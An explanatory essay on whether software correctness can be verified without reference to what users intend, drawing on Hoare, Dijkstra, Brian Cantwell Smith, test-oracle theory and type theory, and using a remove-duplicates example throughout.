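# Can code be verified without reference to what the user wants? The reach of compilers, type checks, tests and proofs

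## Intent, specification and program: what the word "correct" refers to

In software engineering, a program is correct if it meets its specification, which is a recorded statement of required behaviour in ordinary language or in a formal notation that a machine can process. A specification is meant to record what someone wants, but it can miss part of it. "Correct" can therefore mean that a program matches its specification or that it matches what the person wanted, and a program can do either without the other.

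Software tools can check much of whether a program matches its specification. How much they can check whether it does what the user wants is an old question that AI has made practical. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes users who state what they want in ordinary language, accept AI-written code with little or no review, and never look at it again. Compilers, tests and proofs are then the only scrutiny the code gets, if it gets any.

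### From a wish to a running machine

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* lists six layers of a computing system, following the philosopher Giuseppe Primiero: intention, specification, algorithm, source code, machine code and physical execution. Four are enough here. Intent is what the people entitled to judge a program want it to do, including what they have not written down. The specification records some of that intent. The program is the text that a programmer or an AI system writes. The running system is that program running on a particular machine with particular data.

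In the encyclopedia's example, the intent is to have a phone app that filters out annoying calls from call centres. A specification for it might require a blacklist of call-centre numbers, an update every few days, and a check of each incoming number against the list. A program can do all of this without error, and the phone will still ring when a call centre dials from a number it acquired after the last update. The phone's owner will complain that the app doesn't work, even though it meets the specification they agreed with the programmer.

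Jackson's *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* gives definitions that help explain why this is hard to avoid. A requirement is a relationship that people want to hold in the world around the machine. A specification describes machine behaviour that is enough to bring the requirement about, and it may mention only things that the machine shares with the world. Whether a caller works for a call centre is a fact about the world that the phone cannot access. The phone receives a number, so the specification has to be about numbers, and somebody has to assume that the numbers on the list match the call centres that exist.

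The philosopher Raymond Turner, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that a specification has "correctness jurisdiction" over the thing built to it, so if a program conflicts with its specification, the programmer changes the program. Turner admits that this is an idealisation. People also revise specifications, for instance when one misstates what clients wanted, and then the intent has jurisdiction over the specification.

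In 1950, Alan Turing distinguished errors of functioning, where the machine fails to carry out its instructions, from errors of conclusion, where it carries them out but still fails at the task. A program can produce an error of conclusion by faithfully implementing a specification that misstates the users' requirements.

### Verification and validation

Engineers use "verification" to mean checking that a program meets its specification, and "validation" to mean checking that the specification, or the finished program, is what the user wants. In 1984 the software engineer Barry Boehm expressed verification as the question "Am I building the product right?" and validation as "Am I building the right product?"

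Boehm's formal definitions, reproduced in UC Irvine course slides, distinguish verification from validation less clearly than the slogan does. Verification determines whether the output of one development phase fulfils the requirements set in the previous phase. Validation evaluates the software at the end of development for compliance with the software requirements. Under these definitions, both activities check the software against written requirements, so a program that meets a bad requirements document passes both.

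The National Academies' *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) distinguished verification, which shows that the software corresponds to what somebody specified, from validation, which shows that the system meets its operational goals. It observed that practitioners no longer tried to separate the two and ran them as a single activity. Combining them does little harm while the same people do both, but the distinction matters more once machines do the verifying, because a machine can compare a program only with what somebody has given it.

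### "Remove duplicates from a list"

A very small request is enough to show the problem. Lahiri imagines a user who asks an AI system for a function that takes a list of integers and removes duplicates. On the list [1,2,3,2,4] the user might want [1,2,3,4], with one copy of each number. Call this the keep-one reading. Or the user might want [1,3,4], with every number that occurs more than once gone entirely: the drop-all reading. A typical AI response, according to Lahiri, is this program:

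```python
def remove_duplicates(numbers):
    return list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))
```

The inner call builds a dictionary whose keys are the numbers. A dictionary holds each key once and keeps the keys in the order they were first added, so the program returns [1,2,3,4]. This keeps one copy of each repeated number, so a user who wanted every copy dropped has received a wrong program that looks fine.

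The ambiguity arises in practice. *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023) takes the example from HumanEval, a widely used set of Python problems for testing AI code generators. The intended answer there is drop-all, but the paper notes that many people would expect keep-one. According to its documentation, pandas, a Python library for data analysis, lets the caller choose whether to keep the first occurrence, keep the last, or drop every repeated value. *Remove-duplicates*, a manual page for the Lisp-based theorem prover ACL2, gives (1 3 2 4) for the same list, which is also a keep-one answer but keeps the later 2.

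People run into this problem without AI too. On a Python mailing list, Wells (2002), in *Removing dupes from a list*, posted a function that dropped every item that appeared more than once, then wrote again the same day to say the result was wrong because it removed all of the duplicates. The same behaviour would have been correct for the HumanEval problem.

### What each check takes in and what it reports

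Four kinds of automatic check recur in the debate. They differ in what somebody has to supply before the check can run.

| Check | Input | Report | Result for the keep-one program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compilation | The program text and the rules of the language | Whether the text is a valid program, translated into a form the machine can run | Pass |
| Type check | The program text and its types (integer, list, and so on) | Whether each operation receives the kind of data it expects | Pass |
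| Unit test | The program, one input and one expected result | Whether the actual result matches the expected one | Depends on the expected result |
| Formal proof | The program, a formal specification and a mathematical account of the language | Whether the program meets the specification on every input the specification covers | Depends on the specification |

Compilation and ordinary type checking cannot tell the two readings apart. Both readings take a list of integers and return a list of integers, so a drop-all program would pass as well. So would a program that always returned the empty list. (Some languages, F* among them, have types rich enough to hold most of a specification. A type check there can do the work of a proof, but somebody has to write the specification into the types.)

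A unit test does separate the readings, once somebody has picked one:

```python
# keep-one: the program above passes
assert remove_duplicates([1,2,3,2,4]) == [1,2,3,4]

# drop-all: the program above fails
assert remove_duplicates([1,2,3,2,4]) == [1,3,4]
```

Each test settles one input and leaves every other list open. To cover them all, a programmer can write a postcondition, a formal statement of what must hold when the function returns. Lahiri gives a pair of lines that select the drop-all reading, where "result" is the list that comes back:

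```python
# whatever is in the result occurs exactly once in the input
assert all(numbers.count(n) == 1 for n in result)

# whatever occurs exactly once in the input is in the result
assert all(n in result for n in numbers if numbers.count(n) == 1)
```

For the example list, [1,2,3,4] fails the first line because 2 occurs twice in the input, while [1,3,4] satisfies both lines. The second line rules out programs that satisfy the first by always returning the empty list.

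Even so, the pair leaves the order of the numbers open, since [4,3,1] passes. The list [1,1,3,4] passes too, because both lines check only how often a number occurs in the input. A function meant to remove duplicates could therefore add one and still meet the postcondition. A specification is sound if it does not reject acceptable behaviour and complete if it rejects unacceptable behaviour. Lahiri's pair is sound for the drop-all reading, but it is complete only for users who would accept [1,1,3,4], and I doubt many would.

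When Endres and colleagues gave the ambiguous description to GPT-4, an OpenAI model, it produced a postcondition for each reading. The postcondition for the keep-one reading requires the result to contain as many distinct numbers as the input. It is weaker still, since the untouched input list satisfies it. Endres and colleagues argue that a programmer can pick the postcondition that matches the intent more easily than they can spot the ambiguity in the English sentence.

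A program can check a postcondition at run time, on every execution, which catches a violation only when one occurs. Alternatively, a proof tool can try to show in advance that no input will violate it.

### Hoare triples

The standard form for such a proof comes from Hoare's 1969 paper *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, which introduced a three-part notation that textbooks now usually write as {P} program {Q}. It means that if the precondition P is true before the program starts, and the program finishes, then the postcondition Q is true afterwards. In the running example, P is "the input is a list of integers" and Q is whichever postcondition the user has chosen.

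Hoare's own example shows how much the clause "and the program finishes" matters. The program divides a whole number x by another, y, using repeated subtraction. The remainder r starts at x and the quotient q at 0. While y ≤ r, the program subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. Hoare proves, with no precondition, that at the end r < y and x = r + y × q. The equation holds at the start because q is 0 and r is x. Each round preserves it because (r − y) + y × (q + 1) equals r + y × q. The loop stops only when r < y.

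If y is 0, subtracting it changes nothing and the loop runs forever. The theorem remains true because it concerns only runs that end. Manna and Pnueli (1975), in *Axiomatic Approach to Total Correctness of Programs*, call this partial correctness, meaning that whenever the program terminates, its results are right. Total correctness also requires the program to terminate, so the division program needs the precondition that y is greater than 0.

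Besides leaving out termination, the triple doesn't require x and y to keep their original values, though any reader would assume they do. A program can therefore set x to 0, y to 1, q to 0 and r to 0, whatever its inputs, and still satisfy the postcondition, since 0 < 1 and 0 = 0 + 1 × 0. This program always finishes, but nobody would accept it as division. Hoare called the condition expressed by the triple necessary but not sufficient for correctness.

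Hoare wrote in 1969 that the most important property of a program is whether it "accomplishes the intentions of ...". He said a proof can establish this property if the intentions can be stated rigorously as assertions about the program's variables, and if the language as implemented obeys the axioms used in the proof. The proof therefore doesn't cover the step from intent to specification or the step from program to running system.

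### Why every test needs an oracle

Testing, like proof, needs a standard of correctness from outside the program. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues describe a test as a stimulus followed by an observation. Running the program on [1,2,3,2,4] and seeing [1,2,3,4] provides both, but doesn't establish whether the program is right. That judgment requires a test oracle, a term that dates from a 1978 paper by William Howden. The oracle can be an expected value, a rule, another program or a person.

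In the two unit tests above, the oracle is the list on the right-hand side, and whoever typed it chose a reading. More inputs don't remove the need for that choice. Barr and colleagues note that researchers have spent nearly four decades on generating test inputs automatically, with considerable success, and that none of those advances settles what the outputs should be. A tool could run the keep-one program on a million random lists and have nothing to report except that it never crashed. (That report does rest on an oracle, the rule that programs should not crash, and such rules need no knowledge of the program's purpose.)

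Barr and colleagues formally define an oracle as a partial function from test sequences to true or false, so it may give no verdict on some behaviour. They compare it with a ground truth, an imaginary oracle that is always right, and concede that nobody can know it except in trivial cases. (They use "sound" and "complete" in the opposite way to Lahiri. For them, a sound oracle accepts only right behaviour.) When specifications and other automatic sources are exhausted, the final source is a human, who may know of unwritten expectations and norms. They allow, as a philosophical possibility, that human oracles are always right, which would make correctness a subjective human assessment.

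### Two claims

The question of whether code can be verified without reference to what the user wants involves two claims that need different kinds of evidence.

The first claim is that correctness always depends on some intent. The duplicates example supports this, because the program, the machine and the output stay the same while whether the program counts as correct depends on how the request is read. But one example cannot show that this is always true. A program that crashes on every input looks wrong whatever anyone wanted, and philosophers disagree about whether a program has a standard of correctness of its own. Because the claim is about what the word "correct" means, it has to be settled by argument.

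The second claim, which is compatible with the first, is that automatic checks can stand in for most of that intent. People's wishes overlap a great deal, and a tool can build in the common ones. When removing duplicates, pandas by default keeps the first occurrence of each value. A checker with the same default would suit every user who wants to keep one copy, without their having to specify it. But it would also accept a program that keeps one copy when the user wanted to drop them all. This would be a false pass, meaning a wrong program that an automatic check accepts. Researchers can measure how often false passes happen and how much users must add to prevent them. Lahiri expects that amount to be small in many cases but not zero, since the user is the only oracle for a specification.

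## Philosophical arguments on whether correctness can be judged without intent

Brian Cantwell Smith's *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), written for a physicians' symposium on accidental nuclear war, defends the claim that correctness always depends on some intent. Smith argued that people should not feel safer if somebody proved the programs in missile-warning systems correct, because a program with such a proof may still not do what people intend.

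### What a proof of correctness compares

Smith's argument starts from how people build software. Designers first form a model of the problem that keeps some details and drops others. Automatic traffic lights, for instance, are based on a model in which every vehicle contains enough metal to trigger a detector under the road, so cyclists often have trouble with them.

The designers then write a specification and a program in terms of the model. The specification gives the desired result, such as one milk delivery to each store by the shortest total route. The program gives the steps, such as driving four blocks north, turning right and stopping at the grocery on the corner.

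People write both the specification and the program in terms of the same model, so a proof of correctness shows only that the two descriptions agree. A failed attempt at a proof doesn't show which description is wrong. Smith observed that specifications are usually as complex as programs and as prone to mistakes, and that people almost always end up adjusting both until they match. He wanted computer scientists to call the result "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

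His example is a program that splits a number C into two factors. The specification requires the program to take C and produce A and B such that A × B = C. The programmer proves that the program meets the specification, then tries it on 14, expecting 2 and 7, and gets 1 and 14. The program always returns 1 and C. The proof is valid, since 1 × C = C, but the programmer wanted factors other than 1 and C and forgot to specify that.

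Smith's repaired specification adds that neither A nor B may be 1, but a program that returns −1 and −14 still meets it. A further repair could require whole numbers greater than 1, but then no program could meet the specification when C is a prime such as 13, and somebody would have to decide how to handle primes. The mathematics is sound at each stage, and the only sign of a problem is that a person dislikes the output.

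Smith still thought such proofs very useful. Trying to construct one forces people to spell out their model, and they often find mistakes like the 1 and 14 along the way.

### A refrigerator contract and a moonrise

Smith questions whether a more careful programmer would have written the right specification at the start. He imagines a contract with a supplier for a refrigerator, precise enough that the buyer will be happy with anything that meets it. The refrigerator must keep its inside between 3 and 6 degrees Celsius, use no more than 200 watts, cost less than $100 to make and hold half a cubic metre.

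A cold plastic bag could meet the contract's terms, as could a machine that weighs more than a ton or flings projectiles when somebody opens the door. The contract also rules out good refrigerators, because a customer who unplugs one or puts a running toaster inside can complain that the temperature has left the permitted range. The contract is therefore neither sound nor complete. Smith said human contracts work anyway because people read them against a background of common sense, which the programs of 1985 lacked.

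Smith's other main example is a real incident from 5 October 1960, when the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The officials who assessed the threat doubted it because international tension was fairly low, the system was new, and Khrushchev was in New York. In fact the moon had risen and was reflecting the radar signals, which the designers had not foreseen. Smith argued that a formal specification and a proof would probably not have helped, since both would have used the same model of the world, which did not include the moon.

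Unlike the moonrise at Thule, the factoring program bears directly on whether correctness depends on intent, because its specification misstated what the programmer wanted. Everybody at Thule wanted an alarm for missiles and none for the moon, but the system relied on a wrong assumption about what can return a radar echo. That case shows that people can agree completely on what they want and still accept a system that doesn't deliver it.

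Smith also asked whose intent should count. Suppose the people want peace. The President takes that to mean a strong defence, and the Defense Department takes a strong defence to mean nuclear weapons. The weapons designers ask for systems to monitor radar, the computer companies must handle six radar patterns, and a technician must write a program that distinguishes two volts from four on one wire. The program may do what the technician intended without doing anything for peace. Smith did not say which intention sets the standard, but he suggested it could also be what people looking back after twenty years would say somebody should have intended.

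### Giving a specification its authority

In Raymond Turner's account, a specification has jurisdiction, or authority, over the thing built to it. *Computational Intention* (Turner, 2020) begins with the definition of the greatest common divisor: z is the greatest common divisor of x and y if z divides both and is the largest number that does. This definition is mathematics and sets no requirement for any program. It becomes a specification when an agent gives it "normative governance" over a program.

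Turner then imagines finding a program on a scrap of paper and wondering what it does. After a few runs, the finder guesses that it computes greatest common divisors. The definition of greatest common divisor is now a theory about the program. Suppose the program returns 3 for the inputs 12 and 18, where the definition gives 6. The programmer must change the program if the definition is a specification, but if it is a theory, the finder rejects it and leaves the program alone. The program, the definition and the mismatch are the same in both cases, so whether the program or the definition is at fault depends on which one somebody has decided to hold fixed.

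The same switch happens when developers gather requirements. They use interviews and focus groups to form a theory of what the clients want, and revise it whenever the clients say it is wrong. Once the theory is stable, they start judging the program by it. Turner describes this, in Wittgenstein's phrase, as an empirical proposition "hardened into a rule".

In Turner's account, the agent who gives a text authority over a program can be a manager or a standards committee, not just the user. His account therefore supports a weaker claim than Smith's example of the disappointed programmer might suggest. The weaker claim is that correctness requires someone to decide what governs the program, and that person may never run it.

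According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, intentions provide the criteria for judging specifications. The encyclopedia adds that checking a specification against the clients' intentions is hard to automate, because somebody would need access to the clients' mental states.

Some philosophers have tried to avoid appealing to intentions by identifying an artefact's function with what it physically does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies this view to an app that blocks calls from call centres. If the app starts blocking people in the owner's own phonebook, the theory implies that it has acquired a new function and so cannot be malfunctioning.

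Electronic hardware raises the same difficulty. One kind of gate outputs a high voltage only when both inputs are high. If high voltage stands for "true", the output is true only when both inputs are true, so the gate computes AND. If high voltage stands for "false", the output is false only when both inputs are false, so the gate computes OR. The circuit is the same in both cases, and whoever chooses the labels determines which function it computes.

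The philosopher Peter Suber concluded that nobody can assess any program's correctness without considering its purpose. William Rapaport objects that a machine needs no purpose to execute a program, and gives the example of an adding machine, which doesn't know that it is adding. Both can be right, because executing a program is different from judging whether it is correct.

### Dijkstra's two problems

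Edsger Dijkstra, a Dutch computer scientist and leading advocate of formal methods, accepted much of this but drew a different lesson. In *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science* (1988), he wrote that a program by itself is "no more than half a conjecture". He argued that the specification is the other half, and that the programmer's job is to prove that the program meets it. He proposed an introductory course in a programming language that was not installed on campus, so that students could not be tempted to test their programs.

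*Communications of the ACM* printed the talk the following year with seven critical responses, in a debate that Denning (1989) introduced under the title *Teaching Computing Science*. In his closing reply, Dijkstra distinguished the "pleasantness problem" of whether people would like to have a machine that meets the specification from the "correctness problem" of how to design one. He thought the first called for psychology and experiment and the second for symbol manipulation, and he wanted the specification to separate them as a "logical firewall".

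*A position paper on Software Reliability* also uses the image of a firewall. In it, Dijkstra treats the specification as a contract between a program's author and its user. The historian who writes as egdaylight notes that Dijkstra had some misgivings about the name "pleasantness problem", and that he took the step from specification to program more seriously than the step from an informal problem to a specification.

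Smith and Dijkstra hardly disagree about what a proof establishes. Smith would drop the word "correctness" because a proof leaves out intent, while Dijkstra keeps the word for the part a proof can settle. Dijkstra's critics did disagree with him substantively about whether anyone can build the firewall.

Terry Winograd, a computer scientist at Stanford, objected that Dijkstra's picture "presupposes that someone else has done all the hard work" of producing a suitable specification. Winograd asked how one would specify a drawing program. Someone has to decide, for instance, what happens when the user drags the cursor out of the window halfway through drawing a rectangle.

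Richard Karp, a specialist in algorithms at Berkeley, quoted two colleagues with experience of large systems. Richard Fateman described programming as a process of discovering a goal that people had at first specified incompletely. John Ousterhout said that many of the subtlest bugs in his group's operating system came from a mistaken view of how it should behave. He thought that engineers in any new area could not know the right behaviour before building the system.

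Dijkstra conceded in his reply that choosing a specification may be far from obvious, but maintained that separating the question of whether a specification describes what we want from the question of whether a program meets it is useful whenever it succeeds. This is a reasonable claim about good practice, but it doesn't guarantee that the separation will succeed in a given project.

### Objections to verification that concern something else

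Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis published a well-known attack on program verification in 1979. Their main point, as the logician Jon Barwise sums it up in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, was social. Mathematicians trust a published proof because other mathematicians examine it, but proofs about programs are too numerous, long and dull for anybody to read. This is a reason to doubt that a program meets its specification even when somebody presents a proof. It is not an argument about intent, because it would apply just as much to a specification that captured the user's wishes perfectly.

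They also touched on intent, pointing out that people's requirements for a program start out informal, so the step to something formal has to be informal too. A reader with ten years' experience of statistical and econometric software agreed with them in a *Letter to the Editor* (1979), and could not recall a single case in which a proof would have been useful. The letter divided software errors into mistakes in implementing a program and mistakes in its specification. A proof that a program meets its specification can rule out only implementation mistakes.

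The philosopher James Fetzer made the other attack in *Program verification* (1988). He argued that deductive proof works for algorithms, which are logical structures, but not for programs, which cause physical machines to do things. A real computer may misbehave no matter how good the proof is, and people can learn how it behaves only from experience, which leaves some uncertainty. This objection concerns the step from program to running system and doesn't depend on what the user wants.

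Verification researchers replied in *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the editor, that Fetzer had misrepresented their goals by treating an absolute guarantee as the purpose of the field. Barwise added that the gap between model and reality that worried Fetzer exists whenever mathematics is applied to the physical world. An engineer who calculates the load on a bridge also proves things about a model. The quality of the evidence that the model fits is what matters, and Barwise thought that models of computers were better than average because people build computers and know how they work.

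That is a good answer to Fetzer but a much weaker one to Smith, because people do not build the sky over Greenland and have no comparable engineering knowledge of what a client has left unsaid.

### Which gaps can anyone certify closed?

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) combines these worries in a single scheme for AI coding agents. An agent keeps revising a program P until an evaluator E, such as a test suite or a proof checker, accepts it. The evaluator compares P with recorded requirements R under a model M of the conditions in which the program will run. But people care whether P satisfies their intent I in the real world W. The scheme can go wrong in three places.

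| Gap | What fails to match | Example | Can anyone certify it closed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement gap | The recorded requirements R and the intent I | The factoring program that returns 1 and 14 | Not in general |
| Model gap | The assumed conditions M and the real world W | The moonrise alarm | Not in general |
| Evaluation gap | The evaluator's verdict and the program's actual conformity to R under M | A test suite that omits the one input on which the program breaks its specification | Yes, in principle |

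A formal proof can close the evaluation gap because R and M are both fixed texts and the proof covers every execution that M allows. The proof system and the software that checks the proof must both be sound. The argument of De Millo, Lipton and Perlis applies to this requirement, but it has lost some of its force now that people don't have to read the proofs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Konstantine Arkoudas and Selmer Bringsjord reply that a proof checker is a relatively small program, which makes it easier to verify than most of the software it is used on.

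To certify the requirement gap closed, somebody would have to show that R permits exactly the behaviour that the responsible people would accept. Krentsel and colleagues consider two ways of doing this. One is to record people's verdict on every possible execution, and they give three reasons why this is not feasible:

- People hold expectations that they never state until a program violates them. The researchers admit that they themselves had not thought to require a data store to keep the data.
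- People refine their wishes as they see results and meet trade-offs they had not considered.
- A list of every relevant execution would have to describe every relevant condition in the world, which means closing the model gap first.

The other way is to replace the people with something that predicts their verdicts. A predictor learned from past judgements may match all of them and still be wrong about a new case. One written as a formal rule has to capture how people apply unspoken knowledge and change their minds. The paper calls this a "human simulator" and regards it as an open challenge.

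The case against closing the model gap is that no reasoning within M can show whether M leaves out something important, because that depends on the world beyond M. The same problem applies to any more detailed model. Smith had already made this point about simulations, which also run on a model and so cannot test whether it fits the world. Trying the program in the real world provides evidence, but many conditions are too rare, expensive or dangerous to try, and others don't exist yet.

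These arguments are about whether a specification can be certified to match the intent. It may match exactly even though nobody can show that it does. The argument about requirements is also less conclusive than a theorem, because it rests partly on how people behave and partly on how hard it is to simulate their judgement. A much better simulator would weaken it, because a machine could then check a program against somebody's likely verdict without asking them. The check would still depend on what that person wants, since the simulator would be right only when it predicted their verdict correctly.

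### Correctness relative to a fixed specification

Someone who trusts automatic checks can accept all this and still deny that correctness is subjective. Once the specification is fixed, whether a program meets it is a matter of fact, as Smith and Dijkstra would both grant. For example, a user who wanted all copies of any repeated number removed from a list can still agree that the program meets a specification to keep one copy of each.

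But the program doesn't determine which specification to use. Every program meets at least one specification, the one that describes exactly what it does. Smith thought designers feel pressure towards specifications of that kind. Human operators are hard to describe formally, so designers describe the system's internal actions instead. They can then prove that the system will raise the voltage on a certain line, but people wanted to know that it will launch a missile only if an attack is real.

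Correctness is therefore objective, but it is a relation between two texts, the program and its specification. Calling a program correct without saying relative to what is like calling someone taller without saying than whom. Context usually supplies the missing standard, and in software the context is what people want the program for. A few requirements, such as not crashing, hardly vary with context.

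### Laws, standards and professional norms

The law seems to be a standard that doesn't depend on what the user wants. One of Winograd's examples of a working system was a payroll computer that prints a paycheck "with the legal deductions". A program that skips the deductions isn't correct just because the employer would prefer to skip them. Similarly, Smith noted that soldiers have to obey orders, yet a court martial can convict a soldier who murders women and children on strict orders. Societies expect people to interpret instructions in light of norms that the instructions don't mention.

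This refutes the view that a program is correct whenever it does what its user wants, but correctness may still depend on what somebody with authority wants. Legislators and standards bodies also write down required behaviour. In Turner's terms, a tax code becomes a specification for payroll software when somebody gives it authority over that software. Krentsel and colleagues count safety and compliance reviewers among a program's stakeholders, whom they define as the people authorised to judge its behaviour in use, resolve trade-offs and revise the requirements.

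That definition also partly answers Smith's question about whose intent counts. It leaves open who does the authorising and what happens when authorised people disagree. In the paper's example, a networking team and a billing team may read the instruction to "prioritize VIP traffic" differently. The definition also does not cover norms that bind everyone regardless of what any legislator wants, if such norms exist. A program that violates such a norm because its specification requires it to is a bad program, but the fault lies in the specification and in the people who approved it.

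Laws and standards do lend practical support to the case for automatic checks, because they are public and apply to many users at once. A developer who has worked out what the tax code requires can build the rule into a checker, so employers don't each have to explain it.

### When a specification exhausts the intent

Krentsel and colleagues allow that both outer gaps can close in bounded cases. Their example is an 8-bit adder, a circuit that adds two numbers between 0 and 255 and has only eight binary digits for the answer. Suppose the stakeholders want only that, for every pair of inputs x and y, the output is (x + y) mod 256, the remainder after dividing the sum by 256. There are 256 × 256 = 65,536 pairs, few enough for a computer to try them all. The requirement states the whole intent, and the model covers every input.

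The certificate covers only that property. Speed, power consumption and heat tolerance would each need further requirements and a richer model, which could have gaps of its own. Whether the adder counts as correct also depends heavily on the assumption about what the stakeholders want. Given 200 and 100, the correct output is 44, because 300 − 256 = 44. A processor engineer would expect that, but a shopkeeper adding up prices would call it a fault. People still have to settle their intent, but the adder shows that they can do so once, at the start, and leave the rest to a machine.

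In several useful kinds of work, correctness can nearly be judged without reference to intent. Formal mathematics studies the formal system itself, so there is almost no gap between the model and what it describes, although somebody can still translate an informal conjecture into the wrong formal statement. In chip design, an instruction set defines what a processor must do for the programs that run on it. When a developer asks an AI system to make an existing program faster, the old program can serve as the specification, because the new one should give the same results. The developer then does not have to write down many decisions about unusual inputs, but any mistakes in the old program carry over, and testing the new program against the old one covers only the cases that somebody runs.

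### Users who change their minds

Fateman and Ousterhout described people working out what they want while they build, whereas the discussion so far has treated intent as something that exists before the program and that a specification records well or badly. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that handles refunds. A manager may see the need for human approval only after the agent has paid its first four-figure refund.

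The manager may always have wanted large refunds to need approval but never had occasion to say so. In that case, the program was wrong from the start, and the checks that accepted it gave a false pass. Alternatively, the manager may have formed a view only after seeing the refund go through, in which case the program did what was wanted when the checks accepted it, and the requirement changed afterwards. Krentsel and colleagues recognise both kinds of case, but the manager's complaint would sound the same in either.

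Sometimes the answer is fairly clear. A user who had approved the drop-all postcondition and then received [1,1,3,4] would surely say they had never wanted that. The refund case is less clear, and so is Winograd's cursor leaving the window, since most people who ask for a drawing program have never thought about it. In such cases there may be no intent yet to check the program against, and the user's reaction to the finished program partly creates the standard by which they judge it.

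## What can be proved about the reach of tests, types and proofs

If a user has settled every detail, so that each input has exactly one right answer, we can prove how much of that intent a given check determines and how much someone still has to supply.

### What a finite test suite leaves open

A program that reads ten binary digits and answers yes or no has 2^10 = 1,024 possible inputs. Its whole behaviour is therefore a list of 1,024 answers, and there are 2^1024 such lists. Each test fixes one answer. A hundred tests on different inputs leave 924 answers open, so 2^924 behaviours, a number with 279 digits, pass all of them. Only one of these is the behaviour the user wants. Even 1,023 tests leave two possible behaviours, which differ on the untested input.

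If a function has only 1,024 possible inputs, testing all of them would show whether it is correct, but someone must first supply the 1,024 right answers, which together state everything the user wants from the function. A function that removes duplicates from a list can't be tested on every input, because lists can be any length.

The count makes tests look weaker than they are, because nobody picks a program at random from all possible behaviours. A short program that handles [1,2,3,2,4] correctly will usually handle [5,6,7,6,8] correctly too. *A Theory of Test Selection from Formal Specifications* (Bernot, 1992) treats assumptions of this kind as explicit hypotheses about the program. These hypotheses state what must be assumed to infer that a program is correct from the tests it passes, and the number of tests needed depends on how strong they are. A tester who stops after a hundred tests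 is relying on such a hypothesis, even if it is unstated.

### Conditions for a conclusive test

Dijkstra remarked in 1972 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Three years later, Goodenough and Gerhart proved in *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975) that a properly structured test can show their absence after all. Their theorem concerns test criteria, which are rules for deciding when a set of tests is thorough enough. It requires two things of a criterion:

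- **Reliability:** if the program passes one test set that satisfies the criterion, it passes every such set.
- **Validity:** if the program is wrong, at least one test set that satisfies the criterion exposes a failure.

Together these mean that passing one test set proves the program correct. If the program were wrong, it would fail some test set, by validity. But it has passed one set, so by reliability it passes them all, which is a contradiction.

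Each condition is easy to meet alone. Suppose the user wants the drop-all version of the duplicates function and has received the keep-one program.

| Criterion | Reliable? | Valid? |
|---|---|---|
| Test the empty list and nothing else | Yes, since only one test set qualifies | No, the program passes although it is wrong |
| Test any one list | No, the program passes on [1,2,3] and fails on [1,2,3,2,4] | Yes, some list exposes any error |
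| Test every list | Yes | Yes, but the testing never ends |

*Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997) reviews later work on reliable and valid test criteria. William Howden showed in 1976 that no computable criterion is both reliable and valid for all programs. Elaine Weyuker and Thomas Ostrand pointed out in 1980 that, for any given program, every criterion is at least one of the two. If a criterion isn't valid for an incorrect program, the program passes every test set that meets the criterion, and the criterion counts as reliable because the test sets all agree. Agreement among many test sets is therefore poor evidence that a program is correct, because they may all miss the same error.

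Researchers then turned to criteria that people can apply, such as running every statement at least once. Goodenough and Gerhart had already shown by example that covering all statements, or even all paths, is usually not enough. The keep-one program has a single statement, so a test on [1,2,3] covers all of it. The correct output is [1,2,3] under both readings of the request, so full coverage doesn't show which reading the program follows.

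Mutation testing measures a test suite by planting small faults in copies of the program and counting how many of the altered copies produce a different output from the original on at least one test. Because the comparison is with the original program, a suite can score 100% even when the original is wrong.

### Why the same tests can be strong or useless

Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl (2011) argued in *Programs, Tests, and Oracles* that earlier theory had neglected the oracle, the means of deciding whether an observed result is right. They showed that changing the oracle can reverse the ranking of two test suites.

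Their example is a program that runs in rounds. In each round it should output a stored number, which starts at 0, then read a number from −49 to 50 and store it for the next round. Because of a bug, it stores twice the number it reads. One test suite contains all 100 possible one-round tests, and the other contains a single two-round test chosen at random.

| Suite | Chance of finding the bug if the oracle checks only the output | Chance if the oracle also checks the stored number |
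|---|---|---|
| All 100 one-round tests | 0% | 100% |
| One random two-round test | 99% | 99.99% |

After one round the wrong number is in memory but hasn't reached the output, so an oracle that checks only outputs detects no error in any of the 100 short tests. The two-round test misses the bug only when the first input is 0, because twice 0 is still 0. If the oracle also checks memory, the 100 short tests are the better suite.

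The stronger oracle also needs more information, since somebody has to know what the stored number should be. Staats and colleagues, like Barr and colleagues, judge oracles against an ideal standard that represents the true requirements rather than the documented ones.

### What a type guarantees for free

An ordinary type check can't distinguish between the two readings of "remove duplicates", but some types guarantee much more without anyone having to write a specification.

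Wadler (1989), in *Theorems for free!*, studied polymorphic functions, which work the same way for every type of data. Take a function r that accepts a list of any type X and returns a list of the same type. Because r has no operations on X, it can't examine the elements. It can only rearrange, repeat or drop them according to their positions. Wadler derived from the type alone that, for every relabelling a of the elements,

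relabel(a, r(list)) = r(relabel(a, list)).

In other words, relabelling before or after applying r gives the same result. The tutorial *Theorems for free for the unenlightened* gives the example that if such a function turns "schooled" into "shoe", it must turn "SCHOOLED" into "SHOE". A function that removes odd numbers breaks this rule. It turns [1,2,3] into [2], and adding one then gives [3], but adding one first gives [2,3,4], which the function turns into [2,4]. The theorem does not apply to this function, because it looks at its elements and so has the narrower type "list of integers to list of integers".

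Therefore, no function of Wadler's general type can remove duplicates, on either reading. Given [1,2], such a function should return [1,2], and relabelling both numbers as 0 then gives [0,0]. But if the relabelling comes first, the function receives [0,0] and should return either [0] or the empty list. Neither matches [0,0], so the function can't exist.

Generic code that removes duplicates needs a test of whether two elements are equal. The programmer has to pass this test in, so it appears in the function's type. Wadler observes that sorting has the same type as the function nub, which in his paper removes adjacent duplicates and turns [1,1,2,2,2,1] into [1,2,1]. Keep-one and drop-all also have this type, so a reader can't tell from the type which of the four functions somebody wanted.

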